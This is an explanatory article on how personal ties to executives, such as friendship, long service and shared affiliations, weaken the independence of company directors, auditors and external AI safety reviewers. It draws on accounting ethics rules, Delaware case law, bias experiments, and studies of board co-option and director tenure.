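# Personal ties to executives and the independence of directors and safety reviewers

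## What independence means and which personal ties threaten it

In the oversight of companies, independence is an overseer's freedom to judge executives on the evidence, without being swayed by loyalty, debt or affection. An overseer is anyone whose job is to judge executives or their company impartially, such as a director, an auditor, a government inspector or an outside safety reviewer. Money is the familiar threat to independence, as when a director also earns consulting fees from the company, but personal ties can weaken judgement even where no money changes hands. A personal tie is a family, romantic, friendship, household, career or shared-institution link between an overseer and someone they oversee. These ties are harder to count than shares, and most people who know an industry well enough to oversee it also know people who work in it.

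### Who oversees executives

A company's board of directors oversees its executives. The board appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss executives who do badly. Some directors are executives themselves. An independent director holds no management job and has no tie to the company or its leaders that would interfere with judging them, though stock exchanges and courts each have their own test for this. Boards pass detailed work to small committees of directors. An audit committee deals with the accounts and the outside auditor, a compensation committee with executives' pay, and a nominating committee with candidates for the board.

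A board may also form a special committee for a single decision, typically when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence* (2022), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's overview of cases in the US state where many large companies register, describes legal consequences of directors' independence. A court may examine a conflicted deal less closely if an independent special committee approved it. When a shareholder wants to sue on the company's behalf, the decision normally belongs to the board, so the shareholder must show that at least half the directors could not consider the claim impartially.

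The best-known outside reviewer is the financial auditor, a firm that checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion that investors rely on. AI developers now deal with external safety reviewers, who are people or organisations outside the developer that assess its models, risk reports or safety practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose turning this work into something like financial auditing, in which reviewers with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims. They write that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. That material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether negative findings were softened or withheld.

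All these overseers depend on the people they oversee for both appointment and information. A chief executive may suggest candidates for the board, and managers may choose which outside firm to hire. The accounting profession's ethics code treats a reviewer's position as safer when the client requires people other than management to approve the appointment. Directors meet a limited number of times a year and work largely from papers that management prepares. External safety reviewers can be in a weaker position still. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant confidential access through one-off contracts with terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An executive may therefore be able to get an easy review without bribing anyone, by choosing a sympathetic reviewer and supplying a convenient set of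 documents. The remaining protection is the overseer's readiness to ask for what is missing and to report it if the company refuses.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for these problems. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the profession's international code of ethics. IESBA counts more than 130 jurisdictions, including 18 of the G20 economies, that adopt, use or refer to the code.

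The IESBA code divides independence into two parts. "Independence of mind" means that the auditor reaches a conclusion without being swayed by anything that compromises professional judgement. Independence in appearance fails when the circumstances are so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant, but must know enough to understand and evaluate the auditor's conclusions impartially. Gossip and vague suspicion are not enough, because the third party weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

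An overseer can have either kind of independence without the other. Suppose a director plays golf every week with the chief executive but votes to dismiss him as soon as the accounts look wrong. That director is independent in fact, though few shareholders would have believed it beforehand. A reviewer who has no visible link to a company but privately hopes for a job there only appears independent.

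Nobody can inspect a state of mind, and the code warns that bias may be unconscious, so even an overseer's sincere assurance is weak evidence of independence. Rules therefore rely mostly on observable facts, such as who employed whom, who married whom and how long two people have worked together. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), says that independence of mind "is not enough" and that an impartial observer must also see the auditor as independent. This approach removes some overseers who would have judged well and misses biases that leave no trace. It also depends heavily on disclosure, because the imagined observer is assumed to know about a friendship, while real shareholders and members of the public know only what someone has chosen to reveal.

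### Financial ties and personal ties

A financial tie can be measured, so a rule can set a threshold for it, and the overseer can usually get rid of it. Under IESBA's code, a member of an audit team who inherits shares in the client must dispose of them immediately, which removes the threat they created. People cannot dispose of a family relationship or a long friendship in the same way. The code's remedies for close relationships are to take the person off the audit team or to arrange the work so that they do not handle anything for which the relative or friend is responsible. The second remedy is a form of recusal, which means stepping aside from a particular decision or review because of a tie.

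Delaware's courts long focused on money when they assessed directors' independence, and shareholders who alleged only a friendship rarely succeeded. Cleary Gottlieb describes how this gradually changed, and quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's remark in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that people respond to "things other than money, such as love, friendship, and collegiality". Litigants often dispute how strong a friendship must be to disqualify a director.

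Financial and personal ties can overlap. An old friend may also offer future work, and a former employer may still owe a pension. The distinction is useful mainly because a disclosure form that covers only shareholdings and fees will not reveal that someone lives with the chief executive.

### Three families of personal tie

The first kind of tie comes from long service together. A school governor who has sat through ten years of budget meetings with the same head teacher has learned to trust her figures, and at some point may stop checking them. IESBA counts the whole length of an auditor's relationship with a client, including years when the auditor worked for a previous firm. An auditor can become attached to the client and its operations, to its senior managers, or to the financial statements. If the attachment is to a particular manager, the threat shrinks when that manager leaves. Long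 service also helps auditors understand a client, which IESBA recognizes as fundamental to a good audit, so the profession limits senior auditors' years on an account instead of requiring new ones every year.

Social closeness covers family, romance, a shared household and friendship. A health inspector has such a tie if she has to grade a restaurant where her brother cooks or one that her closest friend owns. The code is stricter when the relationship is closer and the other person's job is more senior. Someone with an immediate family member, such as a spouse, among the client's directors may not join the audit team. Someone with a close friend among the directors must consult within the firm, which then weighs the nature of the relationship and the two people's roles. The difference is understandable because friendship, unlike marriage, has no official record, and courts often have to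 infer it from circumstantial evidence. In one Delaware case that Cleary Gottlieb describes, the key evidence was that a director and the controlling shareholder owned an aeroplane together, because sharing one takes the kind of planning that suggests a close and continuing friendship.

Shared affiliations are links through an employer, a university, a funder or a community. For example, a professor on a grants panel may review an application from someone who trained in her old laboratory. The two have never met, but she knows the laboratory's methods, respects its founder and would like its graduates to do well. An affiliation can therefore matter even between strangers, because they may share loyalties and assumptions. It can also mean very little, as when two people attended the same large university in different decades. Cleary Gottlieb reports that in the Delaware cases, sitting on one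 other board with an interested director is not enough by itself to cast doubt on a director's independence, but sitting together on several boards can create a network of ties that does. The courts have usually given little weight to donations to similar causes.

The three kinds of tie overlap in practice. Two people who met at university, worked for the same employer and now share a flat have all three, and a rule that covers only current employment would miss them all.

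### The five threats

IESBA sorts the things that might compromise an accountant's judgement into five categories of threat. A threat is a risk to independence and doesn't imply that the accountant has done anything wrong. The examples in the third column come from IESBA's code, and the last column shows how the categories apply to personal ties.

| Threat | What it means | Example | Where personal ties come in |
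|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the overseer | The auditor owns shares in the client | The overseer wants to keep a valued relationship |
| Self-review | The overseer has to judge earlier work of their own or of their colleagues | An accountant reports on financial systems after installing them | A former employee reviews decisions they took at the company |
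| Advocacy | The overseer promotes the company's position until objectivity suffers | The accountant lobbies for legislation on a client's behalf | Overseer and executives belong to a community that campaigns for the same cause |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the overseer too sympathetic or too accepting | A member of the audit team has worked with the client for many years | All three families of tie, most plainly long service and social closeness |
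| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the overseer from acting objectively | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor after a disagreement | A relative's job or a friendship is at risk if the review goes badly |

Personal ties most naturally fall under familiarity, but the code also lists family and personal relationships as possible sources of self-interest and intimidation. In its account of long association, an auditor may have a self-interest in "maintaining a close personal relationship" with a senior manager. This interest can exist without any fee or shares. Recent employment at the client can create self-interest, self-review and familiarity threats together, which puts a former employee in a more awkward position than an acquaintance.

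Shared affiliations fit the scheme least well. The code has sections on family and personal relationships, recent service with a client and long association, but none on a common university, funder or intellectual community. Those links are covered only if they count as a close relationship under the code's general wording, and an overseer could decide in good faith that they do not.

One of the code's examples of intimidation is that an accountant may feel pressure to agree with a client simply because the client has more expertise on the matter in question. External safety reviewers are exposed to the same pressure whenever a developer's staff know a model better than any outsider can, even if the reviewers have never met the executives. The obvious remedy is a more expert reviewer, but that person is likely to have worked alongside the people under review.

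### When everyone competent knows everyone else

Specialists train in the same few places, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers, so a rule that barred every tie could leave nobody competent to do the review. But excusing every tie on grounds of expertise would give no protection.

The usual safeguard in auditing is to have another qualified person, from outside the team, review the work. IESBA also lists a close relationship between that reviewer and the person who did the work as a familiarity threat. A firm in a large profession can find someone else, but in a field of a few hundred people the reviewer may well be a former colleague of the person whose work is being reviewed.

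The code directly addresses a shortage of experts in one place, its limit on how long a senior auditor may serve a client of public importance. The limit is normally seven years, but an auditor may stay longer if the firm has only a few people with the necessary knowledge and experience. An independent regulator, not the firm, must have provided for this exception and set other conditions, such as a time limit or regular external review. External safety reviewers have no established equivalent of that regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create one, an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke a reviewer's accreditation.

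A second precedent concerns specialists whom auditors consult on subjects outside accounting. IESBA considered holding these outside experts to the same independence rules as the audit team, but in December 2024 its members voted unanimously for lighter requirements. The staff explanation, IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), says full independence rules would be "burdensome, inoperable and unenforceable" for such people, who may have no system for tracking the required information. It does not base this reasoning on a shortage of experts. Under the lighter requirements, the auditor must judge whether the expert is competent, capable and objective, and in an audit must get the relevant information from the expert in writing. These provisions take effect in December 2026, according to IESBA's *Now Available* (2025).

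IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), a set of staff answers, lists possible responses to doubts about an expert's objectivity, including separating the work from the conflict, giving the affected part to a different expert, and asking other qualified people to evaluate it. If none of these reduces the threat to an acceptable level, the auditor cannot use the work even under the lighter regime, however good the expert is. According to the same answers, an emerging field may not yet have the ordinary signs of competence, such as a professional body, agreed standards or much public reputation. AI safety review fits that description fairly well, so a company choosing a reviewer may rely on personal knowledge of who is good, which comes from the ties that independence rules try to control.

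Brundage and colleagues want reviewers who are independent and have deep expertise. Where one organisation lacks the necessary range, they suggest subcontractors or consortia, and they want the number of reviewers to grow quickly. More reviewers would help, but many people with relevant experience gained it at the developers. The same proposal calls for cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between working for a company and overseeing it, or the reverse. Each gap keeps some experienced people out of the pool while it runs, and how long it should last depends on how much a past tie affects judgement.

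## How a personal tie changes an overseer's judgement

A personal tie to an executive can change what an overseer believes about a plan and what the overseer is willing to do about that belief. Both effects can occur in honest people, and the research suggests that such people notice the effects less than they think they do.

### From trust to silence

The first effect of a personal tie is often that the overseer trusts the executive instead of checking, as the school governor may after ten years of budget meetings. This is mostly sensible, because nobody can verify everything and a good record is some evidence. But an overseer who checks less finds fewer mistakes, so the executive's record keeps looking good whether or not the work is good.

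The evidence that reaches an overseer is usually ambiguous, and friends tend to read ambiguous evidence kindly. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a theoretical paper about why auditors approve bad accounts, reviews the psychological research on this point. People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically when they cannot ignore it. Research cited in the paper found that even a superficial affiliation with one side leads people to interpret unclear information in that side's favour. Overseers mostly approve or reject what managers propose, which also makes leniency easy, because people are more willing to endorse someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves.

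Favours create obligation even when nobody asks for anything back. If a chief executive recommends a director for a seat on another board, the director may find it awkward to vote against the executive's pay a year later. Moore and colleagues cite research in which gifts from drug companies biased doctors' judgement, although doctors strenuously deny it. People may also return a favour to someone other than the giver. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac propose that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards typically protect fellow chief executives from tighter board control, as part of a general exchange of deference among top managers. On their account, the exchange can reverse when a chief executive who has experienced stricter control at their own company helps to introduce it elsewhere.

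An overseer who is friends with an executive also has more to lose by objecting. Besides the unpleasant meeting that a stranger would face too, the friend may lose the friendship and some standing in their shared social circle. In Moore and colleagues' account, such losses are immediate and certain, whereas being found out for letting something bad through is a distant prospect that may never happen. People who must choose between a sure loss and the risk of a larger one tend to take the risk.

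### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how these steps combine. An overseer has to decide whether to object to a plan that may be unsafe. Let p be the overseer's judged probability that the plan is unsafe, L the value the overseer places on stopping an unsafe plan, and c the personal cost of objecting. The overseer objects when

p × L > c

or, put another way, when p is above c/L. Set L at 100 and suppose that objecting costs a stranger 10. The stranger's threshold is then 0.10. After reading the evidence the stranger puts p at 0.40, and objects.

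An overseer who is a friend of the chief executive sees the same evidence. The friendship raises c from 10 to 30, which lifts the threshold to 0.30. It also halves the odds that the overseer assigns to the plan being unsafe, from 2:3 (a probability of 0.40) to 1:3 (a probability of 0.25). Because 0.25 is below the threshold, the overseer stays silent.

| Overseer | p | Threshold (c/L) | p × L and c | Result |
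|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40 > 10 | Objects |
| Higher cost only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 40 > 30 | Objects |
| Kinder reading only | 0.25 | 0.10 | 25 > 10 | Objects |
| Friend, with both changes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 25 < 30 | Stays silent |

The overseer would still have objected if the friendship had only made them dread a quarrel, or had only made them read the evidence more kindly. An overseer who considered each effect separately could therefore truthfully report that neither alone would have changed the decision.

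This friend objects only when the evidence would put an impartial reader's estimate above about 0.46, while the stranger objects at anything above 0.10. Friendship here changes the decision only for plans that are neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous, which are the plans where the overseer's judgement matters most.

### Biased valuations in the laboratory

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a loyalty aside when they have reason to. In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms each read five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with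 21% for those working for the investor.

That gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. But the "client" was only a line in a questionnaire, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

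In the second experiment, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same material about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side, then gave the researchers a valuation that the buyer and seller would not see. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

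The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the result, and some the chance of further business from their client. These differences did not significantly affect the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee could not gain from a slanted figure and risked losing a small bonus. The researchers concluded that being answerable to one side influenced private beliefs more than money did.

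Their third experiment came closest to testing friendship. It had another 112 participants and paid every agent the flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns, marital status and hobbies. Private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The researchers had predicted that getting acquainted would widen the gap, but it did not do so significantly. Agents who never met their clients showed less bias than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

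A few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for friendship, and with 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It therefore doesn't establish how much friendship adds to the bias that comes from being on someone's side. The volunteers also played invented roles, and nobody faced punishment for fraud. Some agents may have kept their private figure close to their public advice just to be consistent. Moore and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that working professionals would feel more pressure to be consistent.

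### Why people rarely notice

The agents in these experiments knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but on average their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. Someone who sincerely corrects for the bias they can see will therefore correct too little.

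The researchers' explanation is that once people have looked at a question from one side, arguments for that side come to mind more easily, which feels to them like having good reasons. Overseers who ask themselves whether they are being fair to the evidence therefore rely on a memory that friendship may already have biased.

Moore and colleagues (2006) call the slow version of this process moral seduction, in which pressures gradually build up and slant a professional's conclusions without the professional ever deciding to be dishonest. In their hypothetical four-year example, an auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of the rules in the first year. The client goes slightly further in the second year, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year the auditor is endorsing a clear breach in the hope that the client will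 correct it before the next audit, and by the fourth the auditor and client are working together on a cover-up.

The paper contains no experiment of its own, and it presents as a hypothesis this step-by-step explanation of how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But the explanation fits the threshold model well. Each silence raises c, because an overseer who objects later will also have to explain why they did not object before.

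A judge's friendship raised the same problem in 2004, when Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court publicly refused to recuse himself from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a long-time friend with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. Scalia rejected the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap". The 2010 study discusses the episode and does not suggest that anyone had bought him, only that he could have been influenced without knowing it.

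Penalties do little against unintended bias because they deter only people who know they are shading their conclusions. An investigator may find no incriminating email because nobody intended anything corrupt. Moore and colleagues have more hope for a system in which professionals quickly answer to respected experts inside their own firm whose opinions they cannot guess in advance. Arthur Andersen had an internal standards group roughly like this, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

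The critic Nelson replied that reformers should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier. Better experiments would not completely settle this dispute, because it is partly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is uncertain.

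### The case for friendly boards

In the threshold example, a friend and a stranger see the same evidence. But executives supply much of that evidence, and they may share more with people who are on their side. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this idea mathematically. The steps below follow the working-paper version (Adams and Ferreira, 2005).

1. A company must choose one project. The chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant. The board may learn this independently, but often has to rely on the chief executive. Only a board that knows it can work out which project is best.
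2. The chief executive's favourite project differs from the shareholders' by an amount g. The chief executive also values being in control of the choice, and this is worth b.
3. The board both monitors and advises. With probability π its monitoring succeeds and it makes the choice itself. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, after hearing the board's advice.
4. The board decides how hard to monitor. Its independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and monitoring costs it π²/2I, so a more independent board finds monitoring cheaper and does more of it. An informed board also monitors harder than an uninformed one, because it can do more good by taking over.
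5. The chief executive foresees all this. Sharing information brings better advice but also raises the chance of losing control.

The result is a ceiling on independence, above which the chief executive stops talking. Write V₀ for the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, measured as a variance, and V for the uncertainty that remains after an informed board's advice. When b is larger than V, the ceiling is

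I′ = (V₀ − V) / [V × (b − V)]

with any value above 1 meaning that even a fully independent board hears everything. The top line is the gain from advice. The bottom line grows with b, so the more a chief executive values control, the friendlier a board has to be before he will confide in it.

In the model, V₀ is 1/12. If, for example, g = 1/24 and b = 10, then V is 1/72 and the ceiling is about 0.5. The friendly board is clearly better in this case if the board has almost no other way of learning what the chief executive knows. Shareholders can expect to lose about 0.016 with a board at the ceiling, and about 0.085 with a fully independent board that hears nothing. But with the same g, the chief executive would be willing to talk to a fully independent board if b were below about 5. That threshold is a very high value of control compared with losses of less than 0.1, though it depends partly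 on the monitoring cost that the model assumes. The model shows that a friendly board can be the better choice, but not how often it is.

Even within the model, shareholders may do better with a fully independent board, although the chief executive will withhold some information from it. This can happen when the board has a reasonable chance of learning the facts for itself and the chief executive would be candid only with a very friendly board.

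Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, had already found support for the same idea in survey data from 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. He reported that a lack of social independence can increase a board's involvement and the company's performance, because chief executives and outside directors then exchange advice more often. This supports the part of the argument about advice, but it doesn't show whether friendly directors also stop bad decisions. Field studies of social ties have found both benefits and harms.

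### When better information outweighs weaker monitoring

The threshold example can show how strong the private information must be for a friend to do better than a stranger. Suppose a stranger hears only the official presentation, puts p at 0.05 and stays silent. The chief executive tells a friend on the board enough to bring an impartial listener to 0.50. The friend halves the odds, arrives at 0.33, and objects because that is above the friend's threshold of 0.30. Here the friendly overseer does better than the independent one. If the private account would bring an impartial listener only to 0.40, the friend arrives at 0.25 and stays silent, so the company gains nothing from what the chief executive confided.

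A friendship between an overseer and an executive is easiest to defend when the overseer has no other way to get information, executives would withhold it from a stranger, and the overseer would still act on bad news. It also helps if the executive's aims are close to those of the people the overseer protects, because weak monitoring then does less damage. The Adams and Ferreira model measures outcomes by their value to shareholders, so an overseer who protects the public cannot assume that the level of board friendliness that is best for shareholders is also best for the public.

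The argument for friendly overseers weakens when the overseer can demand documents or does not also advise the executive. Adams and Ferreira examine companies with two boards, one to advise and one to supervise, as in several European countries. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers without helping the supervisors take control, and in their model greater independence no longer harms shareholders. They suggest that an audit committee does part of this supervisory work in companies with a single board. Auditors with a legal right to see the accounts have little need of an executive's goodwill. A right of access would likewise weaken the case for choosing friendly external safety reviewers.

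### What disclosure and recusal change

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a personal tie. The overseer keeps the role and everyone else learns about the friendship. In the threshold example, this leaves the friend's p at 0.25 and c at 30, so the friend still does not object, but other people can interpret the silence differently. If a stranger stays silent, they can infer that an impartial reader would put the risk at 0.10 or less, whereas if the friend stays silent, that figure could be as high as about 0.46. Shareholders who knew about the friendship could in principle allow for this, but they would need to know how strong the friendship was and how much it had distorted the overseer's reading.

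Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally make too little allowance for an adviser's bias, even after the adviser has disclosed the conflict of interest. They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed, meaning that having disclosed the conflict, they feel freer to give in to it. In the threshold model, licensing would lower L. Take a friend with a milder bias, who puts p at 0.35 and objects only if p × L is more than 30. With L at 100, p × L is 35 and the friend objects. If disclosure makes the duty feel partly done and L drops to 80, p × L is 28 and the friend does not object.

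Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, tested this with friendship in particular. They asked 56 experienced company directors to imagine sitting on the board of a fictitious firm, where a cut to research and development spending would help the chief executive to earn a bonus. Some directors imagined that the chief executive was a friend, and some of those also imagined that the company had disclosed the friendship. Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* gives the share of each group that would cut $10 million or more:

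| Situation | Would cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|
| No friendship | 6% |
| Friendship, not disclosed | 28% |
| Friendship, disclosed | 62% |

According to Harvard Business Review's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014), the researchers' explanation is that disclosure made directors feel morally licensed to reward their friend. In a second experiment, MBA students playing shareholders were more likely to agree with the cuts when they knew about the friendship. The disclosure seems to have reassured them, though it should have made them more suspicious.

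The effects are large, but the study was small. If the three groups were about equal, each had fewer than 20 directors, and the gap between 28% and 62% amounts to six or seven people. The friend was also imaginary, so the participants had no real relationship or reputation at stake. Still, they were the kind of people who make these decisions, and the direction of the result matches the earlier work on advisers.

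Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some researchers find that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects of disclosure. But they argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. A sincere friend who has misread the evidence is harder to discount than a deliberate liar, because nothing about the friend's manner suggests a reason to. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect, and argue that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This finding is little reassurance where the company picks its own reviewer, because an overseer competing for an executive's approval would have the opposite incentive.

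Disclosure is still a useful first step, because nobody can ask an overseer to step aside over a friendship they do not know about. Recusal then changes who makes the decision. In the example, the plan goes to the stranger, who objects to it with p at 0.40 and c at 10. Recusal does not require anyone to estimate the friend's bias, or the friend to notice it.

Recusal has drawbacks that disclosure does not. The replacement needs to see the same evidence, and if the chief executive confided only in the friend, the replacement may be back at p = 0.05 and approve the plan. A board could let the friend go on advising without a vote, which would resemble the separation of roles in Adams and Ferreira's two-board model. The friend would then have to decide whether to pass on what the chief executive says in private. The chief executive may stop confiding in a friend who does, but if the friend keeps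 quiet, the people who vote remain uninformed. This choice would matter much less if executives had a duty to give every overseer the same safety information.

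## How long service erodes a director's independence

Long service can colour a director's view of everything on the agenda, so stepping aside from particular votes does not solve the problem. A director who is friends with the chief executive, by contrast, can step aside when the board votes on the friend's pay. Companies and regulators instead limit how many years someone may serve or count as independent. Tenure, the number of years a director has sat on the same board, is easy to measure because listed companies normally publish appointment dates.

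### Familiarity, shared responsibility and knowledge

Over the years, a director gets to know the managers and trust them. She also comes to share responsibility for past decisions, whether or not she likes the managers. Suppose she votes for an acquisition in her third year, and in her seventh the auditors ask whether the business is worth what the company paid for it. To agree that it isn't, she has to admit that she made a mistake. Accountants would call this a self-review threat. It remains after the chief executive leaves, because her vote is still on record. A new director can ask without embarrassment why the company bought the business.

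But the director also learns about the company. She remembers what managers promised three years ago and how the last downturn went, so she may recognize a forecast that resembles an earlier one that failed. This makes her a better adviser and can make her a better monitor. If she learns most in the early years while loyalty and responsibility keep growing, her usefulness should rise at first, then fall once the independence she loses each year outweighs what she learns.

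Vafeas (2003), in *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, tested two opposing views of long service. Under the "expertise hypothesis", it is a sign of commitment and competence, while under the "management-friendliness hypothesis", it is a sign that a director befriends managers at shareholders' expense. Directors with 20 or more years on a board were almost twice as likely as others to work in a profession affiliated with management. They were also more likely to sit on the nominating and compensation committees. Chief executives earned more when such directors sat on the compensation committee, especially if the chief executive was already powerful.

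Vafeas concluded that the results were consistent with long-serving directors being friendly to management, and that they supported term limits. The results don't establish that long service made these directors friendly, since people in management-affiliated professions may have been sympathetic from the start. *The Independence–Tenure Tradeoff in the Boardroom* (2025), which uses data from several countries, also links longer tenure to higher executive pay, but its regressions measure an association too.

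### Co-option

Length of service is easily confused with co-option. A director is co-opted if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. She can therefore be co-opted in her second year of service, if the chief executive has been in office for five, or not co-opted after 15 years, if the chief executive arrived last year. Co-option matters because chief executives usually influence who joins the board, so a director may feel loyal to the one who helped to bring her in.

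Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, define the measure as

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / all directors

It runs from 0 to 1. A second version weights each director by years served, on the assumption that co-opted directors gain influence with time:

tenure-weighted co-option = total tenure of co-opted directors / total tenure of all directors

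On a hypothetical board of ten, the chief executive took office six years ago after two years on the board as finance director.

| Directors | Years on the board | Independent? | Co-opted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8 | No | No |
| Four outside directors who were there first | 14, 12, 9, 7 | Yes | No |
| Four outside directors who came later | 5, 4, 3, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| New finance director | 2 | No | Yes |

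Five of the ten directors are co-opted, so co-option is 0.5. Those five have served 15 of the board's 65 total years of tenure, so tenure-weighted co-option is 0.23. The board is 80% independent by the usual count, but only 40% of its members are both independent and appointed before the chief executive took office. Coles and colleagues call this share non-co-opted independence.

The invented board is fairly typical. Average co-option was 0.47 in the researchers' sample, which covers companies in the S&P 1500 index of US shares from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but only about a third of all directors were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office.

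### How co-opted boards behave

Coles and colleagues measured how strongly poor share returns raised the chance that a chief executive would be forced out. At average co-option (about 0.47), the estimate was −1.33, where a negative number means that worse returns make a forced departure more likely. On a board one standard deviation more co-opted (about 0.79), it was −0.48, and on a fully co-opted board it was −0.09, which is almost no relationship.

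Companies rarely admit to dismissing a chief executive, so the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. This must include some people who left for a better job. In the same regressions, higher co-option was associated with more of these departures overall, once returns and other factors were held constant. So departures under co-opted boards had less to do with poor returns, but these boards did not simply keep their chief executives longer.

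Pay was about 7% higher for each standard deviation of co-option, or roughly $345,000 a year for the average chief executive. The researchers found no sign that the extra pay compensated for greater risk, because executives' pay was no more closely tied to the share price at companies with co-opted boards. Investment in physical assets was also about 3% higher, but this result disappeared when they controlled for industry instead of for each company. They could not tell whether the extra investment harmed shareholders. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that such boards can encourage innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails.

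The conventional measure, the share of directors who are independent, explained little in most of these tests. Coles and colleagues also split the independent directors by date of appointment. Directors appointed after the chief executive were associated with weaker monitoring, and those appointed earlier with stronger monitoring. The earlier directors had often hired the chief executive, which might have led them to defend their choice. On average, that effect, if it exists, seems weaker than the effect of loyalty among directors who owe their seats to the chief executive.

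### Average tenure and company value

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, studied length of service itself. Their sample has 2,222 US companies between 1998 and 2010, again from the S&P 1500. For each company and year they averaged the tenure of all outside directors, which came to 8.2 years across the sample. They then compared this with the next year's Tobin's Q, a ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Leaving out the control variables, the relationship they estimated is

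Q = a + b₁T + b₂T²

where T is average tenure. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve is an inverted U with its top at T = −b₁/(2b₂). They found this shape, with company value highest when average tenure was about ten years and fairly flat between eight and 11.

The effect is small. Increasing directors' average tenure from five years to seven raised predicted Q from 1.697 to 1.720. Compared with companies in the flat part of the curve, Q was about 2% lower at companies with an average tenure below eight years and about 5% lower at those above 11 years. Return on assets, the stock market's reaction to acquisitions and the quality of financial reporting followed the same inverted U.

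The turning point also varies between companies. Huang and Hilary found that a long-serving board did more damage when the chief executive was powerful, which they measured by whether that person had been in office for a long time, had founded the company or also chaired the board. A short-serving board did more damage when the company was hard for outsiders to understand, for example because few financial analysts followed it or their forecasts were inaccurate. A founder-led company in a technically difficult field has both problems, so it's unclear from these results how long its directors should stay.

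### Cause, selection and survival

Long tenure may be a result of company performance as well as a cause of it. Huang and Hilary point out that a struggling company may have trouble attracting new directors, so the old ones stay too long. A successful company may also see no reason to change its board.

To get around this, they looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, which change a board's average tenure for reasons that normally have nothing to do with performance. When a death moved the average towards ten years, the share price rose by an average of 1% over three days, relative to what would otherwise be expected. When it moved the average away from ten, the price fell by 1.4%.

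Investors' reactions to directors' deaths are better evidence of cause than the main regressions, but the mechanism is somewhat uncertain. Most boards have an average tenure below ten years, and on those boards the death of a long-serving director moves the average further from ten. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of a valued director rather than to the change in average tenure. That would still suggest that experience has value, but it would be weaker evidence about which average tenure is best.

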